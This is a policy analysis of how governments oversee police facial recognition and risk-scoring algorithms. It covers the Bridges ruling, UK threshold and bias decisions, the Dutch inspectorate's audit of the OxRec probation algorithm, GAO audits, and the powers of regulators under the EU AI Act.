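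The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police choose their own. A force can therefore change how often it stops innocent people by adjusting the threshold.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition and used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the force to court because he believed its cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff. On the first occasion, in a shopping street, the watchlists had 919 entries and included almost everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of which were wrong, and the police arrested two people.

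In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal. The judges first decided that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion about whom to look for and where. One document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. The force's documents described only the kinds of events and venues where it had already used the cameras, such as concerts and indoor arenas. The judges said a rule on location could, for example, require police to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there.

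The second fault was in the data protection impact assessment. The force had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras would respect the right to privacy. Its rules were too loose for that, and the assessment did not address the resulting risks.

The third concerned the equality duty. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software was more likely to misidentify women or people from ethnic minorities. Bridges did not need to show that the software was biased, and nobody had shown that it was. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but the force could not leave its own duty to a supplier. It also didn't matter that the project was a trial, since a trial is a good time to check for bias.

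The court rejected his argument that the two uses were disproportionate. It considered the effect on each passer-by negligible, and said the effect did not become more serious because many people were scanned. That makes it hard to challenge mass scanning because of its scale.

As a remedy, the court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. It did not decide whether new rules should come from a national code or from each force. It accepted that a force's published policy could count as law for this purpose, so the police could fix the problem by writing better rules for themselves.

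### Testing the live system

The Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police commissioned Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (2023), to test how accurate their software was and whether it treated demographic groups equally. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports results for a watchlist padded to 178,000 images. At a threshold of 0.64 or higher, the software made no false matches. Between 0.60 and 0.62, it made eight, with no statistically significant difference between groups. At lower thresholds, it wrongly matched Black people more often than white or Asian people.

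Eight mistakes are too few to rule out a moderate bias, so the middle result is less reassuring than it seems. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, also warned MPs that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

Results from street use are fairly favourable to the police. POST, Parliament's science research office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6. All but ten were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. The software wrongly flagged about three in every million faces, and wrong matches are the main problem for everyone except the police. The figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, but that is mainly a problem for the police.

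Even one wrong match can be unpleasant for the person stopped. In February 2024, a facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

### The threshold on the national database

The laboratory found a much larger problem in the software that forces use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, evaluated this software, made by Cognitec. The important measure is the false positive identification rate. In a search of stored photographs, it is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nevertheless return a match. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, gives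 the rates:

| Person in the image | False positive identification rate | Wrong results in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The gap between white and Black people is more than a hundredfold. The Home Office's summary said only that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It gave more prominence to the finding that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database.

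By then police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

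If real searches went wrong about as often as the laboratory's, wrong faces alone could not explain a fall of 42 percentage points, and the higher threshold must also have removed many genuine leads. But real searches may go wrong more often, because pictures from doorbells and shop cameras can be blurred or badly lit. The police could have found out by counting how many of a sample of the lost results contained the right person. The figures that Wilding and Boffey report measure how much the police had to work with, but they don't separate right matches from wrong ones.

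Instead of going straight back to the old setting, the council could have used the lower threshold only for serious crimes, or kept the higher one until the replacement software was ready. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told the reporters that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that he doubted a court would accept it.

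Few people outside the police and the Home Office could have objected at the time. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias about a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given that her office talked regularly to the Home Office and the police.

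Home Office tests in 2022, two years after *Bridges*, had already found problems with the database's updated software. It returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men and performed unevenly across racial groups. The police and the Home Office had done the checking that the court wanted, but they kept using the software even though it had failed.

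The Home Office relies on human review to prevent harm. A trained user and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and neither may treat it as evidence by itself. This is better than nothing, but review is difficult because software that picks the closest faces out of 19 million will tend to produce wrong candidates who look a lot like the suspect. The London evaluation that Green cites also suggests that officers trust matches too readily.

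As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match, and a person under investigation may never learn that facial recognition produced their name. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

In December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias and would test it in operation in early 2026. In November 2026, it said that forces could start using the new algorithm in 2027. The Home Office and the police chiefs had refused to tell reporters which threshold the old software was using.

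### The case for police discretion

Police have a strong argument for deciding for themselves where to put the cameras. Crime moves around, and a wanted person could avoid a fixed list of places. Officers looking for a missing child also can't wait hours for a committee to approve a location.

The courts have accepted much of this. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. It allows police to use live facial recognition at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will appear. The claimants argued that the policy still allowed cameras across much of London, partly because officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot.

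The claimants in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) lost in the High Court in April 2026. The judges read "operational experience" as the evidence and knowledge of the whole force, applied alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. They thought the public would expect the police to use such knowledge. They also noted that the force's facial recognition policy has detailed rules on watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

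The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. But the ruling shows only that the rules are clear enough to be lawful, not that they are good. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, and the court refused to consider expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover, because they didn't bear on whether the policy was lawful. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

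The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are a benefit, although police might have caught some of these people anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras helped, because the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

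At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The watchlist clearly included people who were not wanted for arrest, though stopping them may be a sensible use of police time. *Bridges* also concerned who police can put on a watchlist, and the answer can greatly change what the cameras are used for.

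Discretion over places and times is therefore easy to defend, provided that the force publishes its criteria and records its reasons. Discretion over the threshold is harder to defend, because an officer's knowledge of Croydon doesn't help to decide how many wrong matches of Black people are acceptable in exchange for more leads. The threshold also applies to thousands of searches, so someone else has time to examine it before it is used. The forces that complained about the higher threshold knew what they had lost, but the people whom the lower one would wrongly match had no way to complain.

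### A local ethics committee

Since 2019, West Midlands Police has shared some of its decisions with an ethics committee, which the force set up with the region's elected police and crime commissioner. Its members are volunteers from outside the force, including lawyers, data specialists and people with experience of community work. They examine the force's data projects, mostly predictive models, and publish their advice.

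The committee can recommend that the force drop a project, but the chief constable makes the decision. In 2020, its members unanimously rejected a model, built with Home Office money, that tried to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had discovered a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was, and the police stopped the project in that form. It's hard to say how much the committee contributed, since a model that doesn't work is easy to give up. A system that works well enough for the police but treats some people unfairly, like the national database at its lower threshold, is a harder case for an advisory committee.

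A committee of this kind could have published an objection if someone had told it about the 2024 reversal. But the chiefs' council made that decision for every force in the country, so a regional committee could at most have asked its own chief constable to ignore the results.

### Approval and publication in American cities

In Oakland, California, a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the elected city council's approval before they acquire or use surveillance technology. The police must submit a proposed policy and a report on the likely effects. A commission of residents reviews both and advises the council, which has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

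The council can refuse, and in July 2019 it banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. This is a much stronger check than anything in England and Wales. But the ban makes no distinction between scanning a crowd and searching for one murder suspect, so the city also gives up uses that many residents might support. It binds only the city, so county and federal agencies can still run searches in their own cases.

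New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology. For a new technology, the department must publish a draft 90 days before using it and accept public comments for 45 days. The police commissioner has to consider the comments but can reject them all, and the city council has no vote. The law therefore gave no one the power to block facial recognition, which the department had been using for about a decade.

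The act also required the city's inspector general for the police to check compliance. In 2022, the inspector found that the department had largely met the letter of the law, but had grouped different technologies under a single policy and worded its policies too generally for outsiders to check its conduct properly. The inspector recommended a separate policy for each technology and more detail about who receives the data. The department rejected most of the recommendations, and the city council tightened the law in 2025.

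Publication gave the inspector documents to criticise and the council findings to act on. But the stronger law came about five years after the first, and the police kept using their systems throughout. A New York-style law might not have exposed the British decision to lower the threshold, because a department could publish an accurate general policy on facial recognition without mentioning the threshold.

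### The law that the Home Office proposes

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework the same day it published the laboratory's results. The consultation closed in February 2026 with 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced a major expansion of facial recognition. Liberty (2026), the civil liberties group that had supported Bridges, said the government was undermining its own consultation.

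The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statute covering the police and other public bodies. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had asked for this wider scope, naming the tax and benefits departments among others. The government plans to:

- allow police to use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence, and when officers believe wanted people could be in the area;
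- require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race;
- write a legally binding code of practice with the help of a new independent watchdog, which would replace several existing oversight roles;
- let the watchdog ask a court, in extreme cases, to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology.

How much the first of these would restrict police depends on how it is read. If officers need grounds to expect a particular person, they could no longer set up cameras in a hotspot just because crime is high there, as the Metropolitan Police can now. If it is enough that wanted people "could" be present, the rule would hardly restrict anything, because that is true of any busy street in London.

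The Home Office is also in an awkward position to write these rules. It bought the software for the national database, paid for extra camera vans and knew about the bias before the public did. It also uses facial recognition itself. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes the department's documents on using live cameras for immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead the cameras to flag the wrong people. A high threshold would not prevent this, because the software would have identified the face correctly.

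William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, can encourage police forces to follow a code but can't enforce it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan and reported that the forces he had recently watched using live facial recognition did so in different ways. He also asked what would go into the statute and what into the code, who would judge whether a particular technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money.

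The Police Reform Bill should answer these questions, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine how the police use new technology. As of early December 2026, forces still work under their own policies.

The bill's treatment of thresholds will matter a great deal, because a duty to test the software would not have stopped police chiefs from lowering the threshold on the national database. The software had already been independently tested when they did so. A code could require forces to publish the threshold and the error rates for each group, and to get the watchdog's agreement before lowering the threshold. The chiefs would then have had to persuade the watchdog, which, unlike the police, did not need the leads the software produced.

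## Inspectorates, auditors and regulators

British police chiefs could lower the threshold on the national database because no outside body had to agree. Most governments do have bodies that examine agencies from outside the programme, and some of these now look at algorithms. What they can achieve depends mainly on six powers. Suppose an inspector wants to examine the benefits office's fraud model:

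1. Independent appointment: the minister in charge of the office can't choose or dismiss her.
2. Protected budget: the minister can't cut her staff after a critical report.
3. Access to records and code: she can see the model itself as well as the office's description of it.
4. Technical staff: someone on her team can read the code and rerun the model.
5. Power to order a stop: she can make the office switch the model off.
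6. Freedom to publish: she decides what the public learns and when.

Inspectors who can't give orders may still get results by publishing embarrassing findings. A lack of access to information is harder to make up for, because it leaves them with little to publish.

| Body | Independent appointment | Protected budget | Access to records and code | Technical staff | Can order a stop | Can publish freely |
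|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate | Partly: belongs to the ministry, which may not dictate findings | No | Yes, has examined source code | Yes | No | Mostly; ministry sees reports first |
| Britain's borders inspector | No: Home Secretary appoints and dismisses | No: Home Office pays | Relies on the Home Office | Mainly generalists | No | No: Home Secretary publishes |
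| Homeland Security's inspector general | Partly: Senate confirms, president can dismiss | Partly: Congress sets it | Yes, with exceptions for sensitive matters | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Homeland Security's civil rights office | No: answers to the department's secretary | No | Yes, as an insider | Some | No | Limited |
| GAO | Yes: 15-year term, only Congress can remove its head | Yes, from the executive | Yes in law, but agencies may resist | Yes | No | Yes, except secrets |
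| Dutch data protection authority | Yes | Partly: government proposes it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for personal data | Yes |
| Britain's information regulator | Mostly: ministers recommend a candidate | Mostly: fees from organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes, for personal data | Yes |
| AI Act authorities for police and migration | Yes, the Act requires it | Each country decides | Yes, with code as a last resort | The Act requires them | Yes | Limited by secrecy rules |

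None of these bodies has all six powers without qualification. Only the regulators can order an agency to stop using a system, and two of the three can do so only if it breaks data protection law.

### How Dutch inspectors examined a probation algorithm

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, for example on whether someone needs treatment or should stay away from a certain place. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, an algorithm that estimates a person's chance of reoffending from 13 facts, including age, past violence, income and drug use. They use it more than 43,500 times a year.

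*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026, reports the first investigation of algorithms by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). The inspectors worked from January to October 2025, and their method would suit many other systems.

The inspectors began by asking the three probation organisations which algorithms they used. The organisations named seven. The inspectors chose the four that predict reoffending, because officers must use them and the results end up in court. None of the four was in the national algorithm register.

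Next, the inspectors compared OxRec's code with the formulas its developers at Oxford University had published. They found three faults:

- The software had swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it, so it rated prisoners too low and everyone else too high.
- It treated people who had been in prison for less than six months as if they hadn't been there at all. Because of the swap, this mistake happened to cancel out.
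- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending, which made the risk look lower.

The version history showed that these faults dated from 2018. The probation service had also left out two facts that the original model used. It dropped migration background to avoid direct discrimination, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of the points that the original model gave to migrants. The software also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so people who did got scores that were too low.

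To measure how much this mattered, the inspectors then generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

| Risk category from the faulty software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
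| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, a score above 50% counts as high risk. When the software underestimated this risk, the score was too low by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Someone who should have scored 52% might therefore get 47% and be classed as medium risk instead of high.

The inspectorate estimates from this simulation that OxRec gave the wrong category in about 21% of cases. The true share could be higher or lower, because the simulation gives every possible combination of answers equal weight, whether it describes thousands of offenders or none. The inspectors could have found the true share by rerunning the software on real files. A category counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the developers intended, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong about whether the person would reoffend.

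Even the intended version of OxRec was not very good at predicting who would reoffend. The developers trained it on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, OxRec gives the first a higher score about 75% of the time in the Swedish data but only 68% in the Dutch data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The developers lowered all the Dutch scores because they were too high overall, but did not retrain the model. The Dutch version also defines 11 of the 13 facts it uses differently. For example, it counts volunteering and looking after children as having a job.

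### Paperwork, warnings and working habits

Data protection law required the probation service to carry out an impact assessment for its algorithms. The service had assessed its advisory work as a whole, but the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that this assessment did not mention algorithms.

In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that the algorithm didn't ask about ethnicity, and the minister gave parliament a similar answer. Neither tested whether Van Dijck was right. The service also argued that the neighbourhood score had a "minimal impact", changing predictions by 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors saw this as a reason against using the score, since a factor that barely improves predictions is hard to justify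 if it may discriminate.

Finally, the inspectors looked at how officers used the scores. The official instructions say that OxRec supports an officer's judgement and doesn't replace it. But a training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Officers are asked to enter their conclusion immediately after the software displays the score, and they have to explain any disagreement with it. In 2023 and 2024, officers' conclusions matched OxRec 78% of the time. This doesn't prove that they deferred to it, since their own assessment of the same facts could have led to the same conclusion. The inspectors interviewed only five officers, some of whom said the score could settle a doubtful case, while others felt free to depart from it.

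### What the probation service did next

The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. In the final report, they called it logical to fix the faults as soon as possible and to suspend OxRec if the repairs would take long. But they hadn't studied the consequences of suspending it, which the service had told them would be very harmful. Their advice was rather gentle for an algorithm that had never worked as intended, and the inspectorate had no power to do more than recommend.

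According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times between the first warning and the pause. The later pages of the letter are dated 19 December 2025, which suggests that the ministry had a draft response almost two months before the report came out.

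A member of parliament sent questions the day after publication. The exchange, Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), confirms that the service had used OxRec since 2018.

The inspectorate considers the current use of neighbourhood and income unlawful, because the service never met the conditions for using information that may act as a proxy for ethnicity. The state secretary said in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026) that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions and that the service would investigate. These positions are compatible in principle, but the service had five years to examine its algorithm for discrimination and is only doing so now.

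The other dispute is whether OxRec is AI. The service thought it wasn't, because the algorithm doesn't keep learning. The inspectors replied that the EU's AI Act doesn't require this, and that OxRec's weights come from data, not from rules that people wrote. If they are right, the Act's strict requirements will apply to OxRec from August 2030. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The inspectors didn't need to settle that question to find the swapped formulas, because their remit covered algorithms of any kind.

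They did not examine how the wrong scores affected anyone's sentence. They found 97 published court rulings that mentioned OxRec, but courts publish only some of their rulings. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says nobody can now determine whether officers would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct their judgement. That may be true of many cases, but someone could at least recalculate the scores and identify the people whose category changed.

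### Britain's borders inspector and the Home Secretary

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines the Home Office's immigration work, but the Home Secretary appoints the inspector and the Home Office pays for the inspectorate. Under the UK Borders Act 2007, the inspector sends reports to the Home Secretary, who lays them before Parliament and may remove material that could endanger national security or a person's safety. The Home Office has aimed to publish within eight weeks, but the Act sets no deadline.

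In February 2024, the Home Secretary dismissed the inspector, David Neal, after he gave a newspaper unpublished findings about border checks on private flights. Days later, the Home Office released 13 of his overdue reports together. The Home Office could reasonably object that an inspector who leaks is hard to trust with sensitive material, but Neal also had reason to complain that his reports were of little use until the department he had inspected published them.

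Delay in publishing an inspection is especially harmful when the subject is software. If the Home Office took a year to publish an inspection of the tool that recommends people for removal, it might have changed the tool by then and could dismiss the findings as out of date. During that year, lawyers for people facing removal wouldn't know what the inspectors had found.

The inspectorate warned that the visa streaming tool's ratings might end up deciding applications, but the Home Office kept using the tool until campaigners went to court.

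### Removing the watchdogs inside American agencies

Large US federal agencies have an inspector general, who works inside the agency but reports to both its head and Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The notice rule can therefore delay a dismissal and make it more embarrassing, but it can't prevent one.

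Homeland Security's inspector general kept his job. His office had already shown why someone should check an AI inventory. It found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The office also praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

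The office has continued to criticise the department since the dismissals elsewhere. *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes an August report that found ICE had spent millions on inadequate tools for its investigators. However, outsiders cannot know which investigations the inspector general decided not to open.

The department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had less protection. It investigated complaints and advised on how new technology might affect people's rights. In March 2025, Homeland Security cut almost all of its roughly 150 staff, along with two offices that helped immigrants and detainees with complaints. A spokesperson said these offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. The department later said it would keep performing its legal duties, with far fewer people. A legal duty to have such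 an office is a weak safeguard if the department can decide how many people work there.

GAO's *Immigration Detention*, published in November 2026, found that three of the four Homeland Security bodies that inspected detention centres had changed how often they did so or stopped between fiscal year 2024 and July 2026. The average number of people detained grew by more than half in the year to April 2026, to 61,817, and ICE relied more on centres inspecting themselves. ICE hadn't used its own evidence to find out what effect this had. These inspections cover things that inspectors can see, such as food and medical care. A department that accepts less outside checking of these is unlikely to insist on more for AI risk scores.

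### Checking an inventory without checking the systems

GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, is more independent of the agencies. In February 2026, it found that Homeland Security's latest AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. The check probably followed up on GAO's 2023 recommendation that the department complete its inventory. GAO had found that the department's first attempt still had gaps, so the latest inventory is an improvement.

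A complete entry may contain very little evidence. By June 2026, the entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-scanning app, answered the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes notes that the entry gave no results or error rate. An auditor who checks only whether the field is filled in would have to pass it.

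Auditors find more when they check what agencies report. In 2024, GAO examined two cybersecurity tools in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one wasn't AI. The department had not made sure that the data behind the other tool was reliable. The sample was tiny, but it revealed a fault in how the department compiled the whole inventory, which was that it had not been verifying whether entries described AI.

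This also explains why GAO was satisfied with the 2026 inventory while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford were not. GAO checked whether the department had answered the questions, whereas Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the answers let the public judge the risks. Officials could quote GAO's finding as a general endorsement, much as Australian ministers quoted the Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt. Auditors can make their findings harder to use this way by stating prominently what they didn't test.

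### When agencies don't hand over the records

GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them, though it rarely does. Its audit of the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, shows how much an agency can still withhold. President Trump created the initiative in January 2025 and ordered agencies to give its central office access to all their unclassified records and systems. The audit covered data security, not AI, but an inspection of a fraud model would need the same kinds of record, such as who could open and change which files.

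GAO worked on *DOGE* (2026), which covers six agencies, from March 2025 to September 2026. Four of the agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and were used to manage contracts, grants and staff records, among other things. These agencies didn't give GAO enough information to determine whether team members could view or alter the personal information. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs, which had both lost their inspectors general in January 2025, did not say which systems their teams could use.

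The evidence on safeguards was just as patchy:

| Agency | What it gave GAO about its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four had security training, but nothing to show that the rest were trained |
| Education | Security rules signed by five of six team members |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Proof of one background check under way and one from 2017, but not whether the person had passed |
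| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Small Business Administration, Veterans Affairs | No response on safeguards |

Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, writes that GAO's audit left it unclear whether the agencies had protected the public's data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, adds that two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

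The missing records don't prove that anyone misused the data. An audit can also clear an agency that cooperates. In April 2026, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had opened any of the labor relations board's systems in the months it examined. At the Treasury's payments bureau, it found weak safeguards and one case in which a team member failed to secure information. GAO made six recommendations to the bureau and reports that it had carried out none of them by September.

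GAO had nearly all six powers on the list, including an independent head, money from Congress and the freedom to publish. But it couldn't compel agencies to respond without going to court or getting help from Congress. It could at least publish the names of agencies that failed to respond, whereas the borders inspector would have needed the Home Secretary to publish them.

This case may be unusual, because agencies often do what auditors recommend. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Homeland Security, reports that agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. Homeland Security's rate was 86%, although 507 recommendations to the department were still open in July 2026. These rates are too high to dismiss recommendations as useless, but they treat all recommendations alike, so a department could achieve a high rate by fixing its forms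 and leaving the hardest problems alone. Five years is also longer than ICE used some of the tools in its inventory.

An acting Comptroller General signed the letter because GAO had no permanent head. The president nominates the next permanent head, usually from names suggested by a congressional commission, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The choice matters a great deal, even though a 15-year term protects whoever is appointed.

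### Regulators that can give orders

The Dutch data protection authority has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023. It publishes regular reports on their risks, brings other supervisors together and explains how the rules apply. In the probation inspection, for example, the inspectors interviewed the authority's algorithm department and used its guidance on human review to judge whether probation officers could really disagree with OxRec. This let them apply existing standards without becoming experts in every area of law.

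The Dutch data protection authority's coordinating role gives it no new power to ban an algorithm. It still issues orders and fines under data protection law, which it used to fine the tax authority over the childcare scandal. That law covers most systems that score people, since they use personal data, and a missing impact assessment is clearly a breach. The law is less suited to faults that have little to do with how an agency handles data, such as the strict repayment rule that ruined parents in the scandal.

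Britain's information regulator, the ICO, can also investigate, order an organisation to stop using data and impose fines. In 2022, it began a two-year trial of fining public bodies only in the most serious cases and otherwise issuing public reprimands, and it later decided to continue the policy. In 2024, it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for exposing the details of its entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy.

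The UK Information Commissioner's Office argues that fining a public body takes money from public services and so punishes the people the breach has already harmed. That is largely true. If a regulator fined the benefits office £5 million, claimants might wait longer for their payments, while the manager who approved the fraud-detection model would lose nothing.

Sparing public bodies fines makes sense only if something else makes them change. A reprimand causes the benefits office some embarrassment but lets it keep its savings. An order to stop using the model until it passes a test takes no money from claimants and gives the office a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. The ICO has this power and sometimes uses it against the government. In March 2024, it issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office over a pilot, which had already ended, that fitted migrants with GPS tags. The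 department hadn't properly assessed the intrusion into the migrants' privacy.

A regulator also has to know about a problem before it can act. The ICO could have demanded documents about the bias in the police database, but it didn't find out about the bias in time.

### The AI Act's supervisors for police and migration

The European Union's AI Act requires each country to name authorities that will enforce it. For high-risk systems used in policing, migration, border control and the courts, Article 74 requires a country to choose its data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence. It can't simply appoint a unit of the interior ministry, which might then be supervising the ministry's own police.

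These authorities will be able to demand a system's documentation and the data its developers used to train and test it. They will also be able to see the source code if other tests have not been enough and they need the code to judge whether the system complies. If police or immigration authorities developed the system themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only staff with the right security clearance may read them. The supervisors can order corrections and, if these don't work, restrict the system or have it withdrawn.

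Secrecy makes the supervisor especially important. Agencies and suppliers register these systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which under Article 49 only the European Commission and the national authorities for these areas can read. Journalists and travellers can't use it to find out that a border force has started scoring travellers. Some secrecy is sensible, since a smuggler could learn from a detailed description. But knowing that a system exists would help a smuggler much less, and the Act could have made at least each system's name and general purpose public.

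The secret section still has an advantage over an ordinary inventory, because the supervisor can see systems that agencies would never list publicly, provided the agencies register them. A probation service that believes its algorithm isn't AI would not register it, and the supervisor might never learn that there was a classification to dispute.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets each country decide whether, and how much, to fine its own public bodies. Most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a government can set the maximum for its own police at zero. European data protection law gives countries the same choice, and Germany generally exempts its public authorities from such fines, while the Netherlands does not. A regulator can stop a system even where it cannot issue fines, so a country without fines can still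 have effective supervision, though it will depend more on the regulator's willingness to order the police to switch a system off.

Most of this will have little effect for years because the EU has postponed the main duties. Until those duties apply, the existing inspectorates and data protection regulators will have to do most of the supervision.

### What an inspection catches, and what an agency sees first

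In the OxRec case, the probation service had assessed its own work. A better assessment would probably have caught the neighbourhood score, since the standard Dutch questions cover which groups an algorithm might disadvantage. It would have been much less likely to catch the swapped formulas, because the staff filling in the form would have described the published algorithm, which they believed they were using. Finding that error required someone to compare the code with the published algorithm.

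Inspectors also see problems that an agency no longer notices. The service knew about Van Dijck's warning and had decided that he was wrong. An assessment would probably have repeated that decision, because the same people would have written it. Whoever made the podcast comparing officers' judgement to a coin toss must have thought it was helpful advice, and few assessment forms include a question about the content of training podcasts.

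However, the inspectors arrived seven years late. If officers used OxRec at the 2023–24 rate throughout, they had produced about 300,000 scores by then. A programmer at the probation service could have found the swap in 2018 by calculating a few scores by hand from the published formula. Staff could also have retrained the model on Dutch data before the launch, when nobody depended on it. By 2025, suspending it meant changing the daily work of probation officers across the country.

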